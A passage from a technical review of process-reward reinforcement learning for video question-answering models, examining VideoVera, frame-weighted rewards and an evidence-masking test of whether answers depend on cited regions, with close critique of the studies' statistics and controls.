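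The estimate of where the evidence lies can also be wrong. If the question is what a man does after he closes the fridge, the frames that best match the question probably show the fridge, but the answer comes later. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is less reliable when the evidence is subtle or spread over many frames.

With 16 frames, the method averaged 56.8 percent over six benchmarks, compared with 55.4 percent when every frame had the same weight. Equal weights give every response the same reward, which cancels out in GRPO, so this control should be equivalent to one that leaves the reward out. However, the control without the reward averaged 54.4 percent, and the two differed by 2.4 points on Video-MME. Chance or some unreported difference in set-up can therefore shift the average by almost a point, compared with a gain of 1.4 points from the frame weights.

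Two other controls are of little use. The six scores for ordinary GRPO and the six for the method without its supervised start are identical to scores that Feng and colleagues had already published for variants of Video-R1. Both sets of scores probably come from that earlier paper. If so, the second set does not test the new reward.

### Steps derived from annotations

VideoVera, from November, uses rules to check reasoning steps. Ma and colleagues start from datasets in which people or instruments have already recorded what happens: timed kitchen actions, the positions of objects in scanned rooms, and routes through buildings. A program turns each record into a question, an answer and the steps that lead to the answer. In one example, the annotated actions are taking a pot at 3.1 seconds, putting it down at 4.1, taking a spoon at 6.6 and stirring oats at 7.8. The question asks for the order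 of the four actions, and the reference steps list them in that order.

The pipeline covers eight tasks on space, routes and time, and has about 27,000 training examples and a separate benchmark of 1,000. Two people reviewed 800 examples without seeing the generated answers. They agreed with 97.9 percent of the answers, and the reference steps were valid in 97.4 percent of cases.

The policy writes its steps in a fixed format, and a program looks for the longest sequence of steps that appears in the same order in both the response and the reference. If that sequence has $K$ steps, the response $N$ and the reference $M$, the step score is

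$$R_p = \frac{2K}{N + M}$$

Missing, extra, false and misplaced steps all lower the score. The total reward for a response in the right format is

$$R = 0.05 + 0.40\,A + 0.45\,R_p + 0.10\,A\,E$$

where $A$ is 1 for a correct answer and $E$ is 1 if all the steps match exactly. A response in the wrong format gets 0.

Suppose the reference has six steps and the policy writes five, four of which match in order. The step score is $8/11 \approx 0.73$. The total is $0.05 + 0.40 + 0.45 \times 0.73 \approx 0.78$ if the answer is correct and 0.38 if it is wrong. A wrong answer after perfect steps scores 0.50, slightly more than the 0.45 for a correct answer with no correct steps.

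The group trained Qwen3-VL-8B with this reward and, from the same starting point, with a reward for the answer alone. All figures are percentages of the 1,000 benchmark examples:

| Model | Answer correct | All steps correct | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.9 | 9.5 | 9.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 47.7 | 15.0 | 14.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.8 | 19.1 | 19.1 |
| Outcome reward | 52.3 | 23.0 | 22.2 |
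| VideoVera reward | 55.8 | 24.5 | 22.9 |

Most of the improvement in the steps came without any reward for them. Outcome-only training raised the share of fully correct responses by 12.9 points over the base model, and the process reward added another 0.7 points. Part of the 12.9-point gain comes from the initial supervised training, which gave both models 1,600 examples of correct steps in the required format.

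### Seven examples in a thousand

The 0.7-point gain corresponds to 229 successes instead of 222. Ma and colleagues report a 95 percent confidence interval that excludes zero, but their own counts suggest that it should include zero. Of the 434 examples that both models answered correctly, VideoVera had all the steps right in 229 and the outcome-only model in 208. VideoVera gained 24 of these successes and lost 3 relative to the outcome-only model. These 229 are all of VideoVera's successes, but the outcome-only model has another 14 on examples that VideoVera answered wrongly.

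In total, VideoVera gained 24 examples and lost 17. With so few differences, the interval runs from about −0.6 to 2.0 points, so the gain could easily be due to chance. The 3.5-point gain in answer accuracy is better supported, with an interval of roughly 0.6 to 6.4 points. Both intervals account only for the choice of questions, and another training run could give a different result.

In the same counts, none of the 124 examples that only VideoVera answered correctly had all the steps right. The improvement in answers therefore did not come from more complete reasoning, although partly correct steps may have helped. The share of individual steps that VideoVera got right rose from 61.3 to 63.7 percent, and most of the gain was in steps that the model could not copy from the question.

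On four outside benchmarks, the process reward made little difference overall. The four scores average 47.5 percent for the base model, 48.0 for outcome-only training and 47.8 for VideoVera. VideoVera did better than outcome-only training on SAW-Bench, a test of spatial awareness (43.0 against 41.1 percent), and worse on TOMATO, a test of motion and order (35.8 against 38.5). In some of the TOMATO errors, the model split a single movement in two, for example answering "right, then left" when the hand only moved left. Training on routes with many turns may have caused this.

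### Correct steps that the answer doesn't need

A reasoning step is correct if it is true of the video. The answer depends on the step if changing it, or hiding the evidence for it, would change the answer. Neither property guarantees the other. A model can guess the answer from the question's wording and then describe the scene accurately, or it can misread the scene and base its answer on that mistake. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that VideoVera's reward covers only correctness.

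Two of their experiments show how much correct steps depend on the video. In the first, they gave each model its own correct answer and had it write the steps again, with and without the video. VideoVera's steps were all correct in 44.4 percent of cases with the video and 36.4 percent without it, so most of the correct sequences could be reconstructed from the question and the answer. This is impossible when videos with the same question and answer require different actions. Among 150 route steps of this kind, the model got 45 right with the video and none without it.

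In the second experiment, Ma and colleagues replaced each video with another from the same task and kept the original question and reference steps. The share of fully correct responses fell from 22.9 to 13.8 percent for VideoVera and from 22.2 to 11.4 percent for the outcome-only model. They take the fall as evidence that the models use the video. But VideoVera kept 60 percent of its success rate with the wrong video, compared with 51 percent for the outcome-only model, and its lead grew from 0.7 to 2.4 points. The process reward may have partly taught VideoVera which steps usually go with a question.

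*VLX-VR* (2026) reports that 96.2 percent of the reasoning behind one model's correct answers was consistent with the reference reasoning, but cautions that this doesn't guarantee the text reveals how the model decided. *VideoAuto-R1* (2026) compared video reasoning models with and without step-by-step reasoning and found that the steps were often redundant.

### Blacking out the cited evidence

In the November study that also failed to reproduce the collapse of small models on CLEVRER, Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy tested dependence directly. They trained models with two to three billion parameters to cite evidence for every step, as a time span and a box around part of the picture. The test has three runs:

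1. The model answers a question, and the program records the regions it cites.
2. The model answers again with those regions blacked out.
3. The model answers again with boxes of the same size blacked out at random positions in the same frames.

The test compares the share of originally correct answers that become wrong in the second run with the share that become wrong in the third. If the answers depend on the cited region, more of them should become wrong in the second run. The comparison is necessary because any black box can disrupt a model's answers, whatever it covers.

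| What the test blacks out | Answers lost | Answers lost with equal regions elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVRER, cited boxes | 9.7% | 4.5% |
| CLEVRER, cited boxes, only answers that need the video | 12.4% | 5.7% |
| NExT-QA, cited boxes | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| NExT-QA, cited boxes, only answers that need the video | 4.5% | 3.9% |
| NExT-QA, cited people and objects in every frame | 10.2% | 5.5% |

The first four rows each combine five models. On CLEVRER, hiding the cited boxes reduced the number of correct answers about twice as much as hiding other regions did, but on NExT-QA it made almost no difference. A single model trained on both datasets shows the same contrast, with a gap of 8.9 points on CLEVRER and 0.3 on NExT-QA.

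Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy checked the main alternative explanations for the low NExT-QA figure. Some answers don't need the video, so they repeated the comparison on answers that became wrong when every frame was black. The gap was still only 0.6 points. The random boxes also covered nearly 40 percent of the cited area on average, which weakens the comparison, but the gap was at most 0.6 points where the two did not overlap. Badly placed boxes did not explain the low figure either, since the gap ranged from −0.1 to 1.1 points across the five models when every box matched an object detector's result.

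CLEVRER required a different check because its scenes are mostly empty floor, so a random box usually hides nothing of interest. When the random box covered another object, the gap remained for the four models trained on CLEVRER but almost vanished for the fifth, which was trained only on NExT-QA. The fifth model's boxes were rarely on the object it named.

### Why the NExT-QA answers survived

Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy say the NExT-QA result is unsurprising given how they trained the models. Each citation covered about two of the 16 frames, but the people and objects named in the steps were visible in an average of 14. In one case, a model correctly cited a baby in three frames and kept its answer when all three boxes were blacked out. Hiding the named people and objects in every frame widened the gap to 4.7 points (last row of the table).

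The training examples also did little to make the models rely on their citations. A larger model wrote the steps after being given the right answer, and the same steps accompanied both a correct and an incorrect option. In a manual check of 100 examples, 92 only located and described something. CLEVRER's steps came from programs that compute the answer. The two datasets differ in the content of the steps, the form of the citations and how often the evidence reappears, and only the last difference has been tested separately.

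A small gap can mean that the model ignores the cited region, or that it uses the region but finds the same evidence elsewhere when the region is hidden. About 70 percent of the steps cited another place in the same frame when the region was hidden, which fits the second explanation.

Even a large gap doesn't show that the model reaches its answer through the written steps. On CLEVRER, hiding the annotated evidence affected models that wrote no steps just as much. The steps are also a poor guide to whether an answer is right. In 100 NExT-QA responses that one author checked by hand, the steps supported the model's verdict in 50 of 79 correct cases (63 percent) and 13 of 21 wrong ones (62 percent).

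### When process rewards make a difference

Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy also tried three process rewards together on CLEVRER. The first rewarded boxes close to the reference boxes. The second rewarded steps that matched the reference in content and order. The third gave credit if removing a step and everything built on it made a frozen copy of the model assign a lower probability to the right answer. This was the closest of the three to rewarding the answer's dependence on the reasoning steps. Accuracy was 86.7 percent with these rewards and 87.0 percent without them.

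Their repeated runs show that a single comparison can mislead. With the first random seed, the overlap between cited boxes and the objects they named was 1.7 points higher with process rewards than without. But two runs without process rewards also differed from each other by 1.5 points, and the intervals for both differences excluded zero. Over all the runs, process rewards improved overlap by 0.7 points, about as much as results varied between seeds.

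| Method | Model size | Questions for reinforcement learning | Accuracy without process reward | Accuracy with process reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessThinker | 8 billion | 1,250 | 57.6% | 59.7% |
| VideoVera, small training set | 8 billion | 5,600 | 51.2% | 51.6% |
| VideoVera, full training set | 8 billion | 25,629 | 52.3% | 55.8% |
| Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy | 3 billion | 1,500 | 87.0% | 86.7% |

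Model size may matter, since the only clear null result comes from the smallest model. But none of these studies trained models of different sizes with the same process reward, and their tasks also differ. The CLEVRER model had already learned from exact reference steps and scored 85.1 percent before reinforcement learning, so the process rewards could add little.

The amount of training may partly explain why the results differ. VideoVera's process reward added 0.4 points to answer accuracy with the small training set and 3.5 with the full one. But accuracy with the process reward fell to 50.5 percent at an intermediate size before rising to 55.8. ProcessThinker gained 2.2 points from only 1,250 questions, but it generated many continuations for each, and its reward is largely a finer-grained outcome reward. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy's null result comes from 1,000 training steps and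 two or three runs per method, which they say is too little to rule out a small effect.

How a process reward grades the steps also matters. In VideoVera's smaller experiment, 18.5 percent of responses had everything right without a process reward, 18.7 percent when the reward gave credit only for a perfect sequence, and 20.2 percent when it gave partial credit. Crediting each step separately can do harm if the reward's weight is too high. When Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy did this at full weight, training became unstable and accuracy fell to 84.2 percent, below its level before reinforcement learning.
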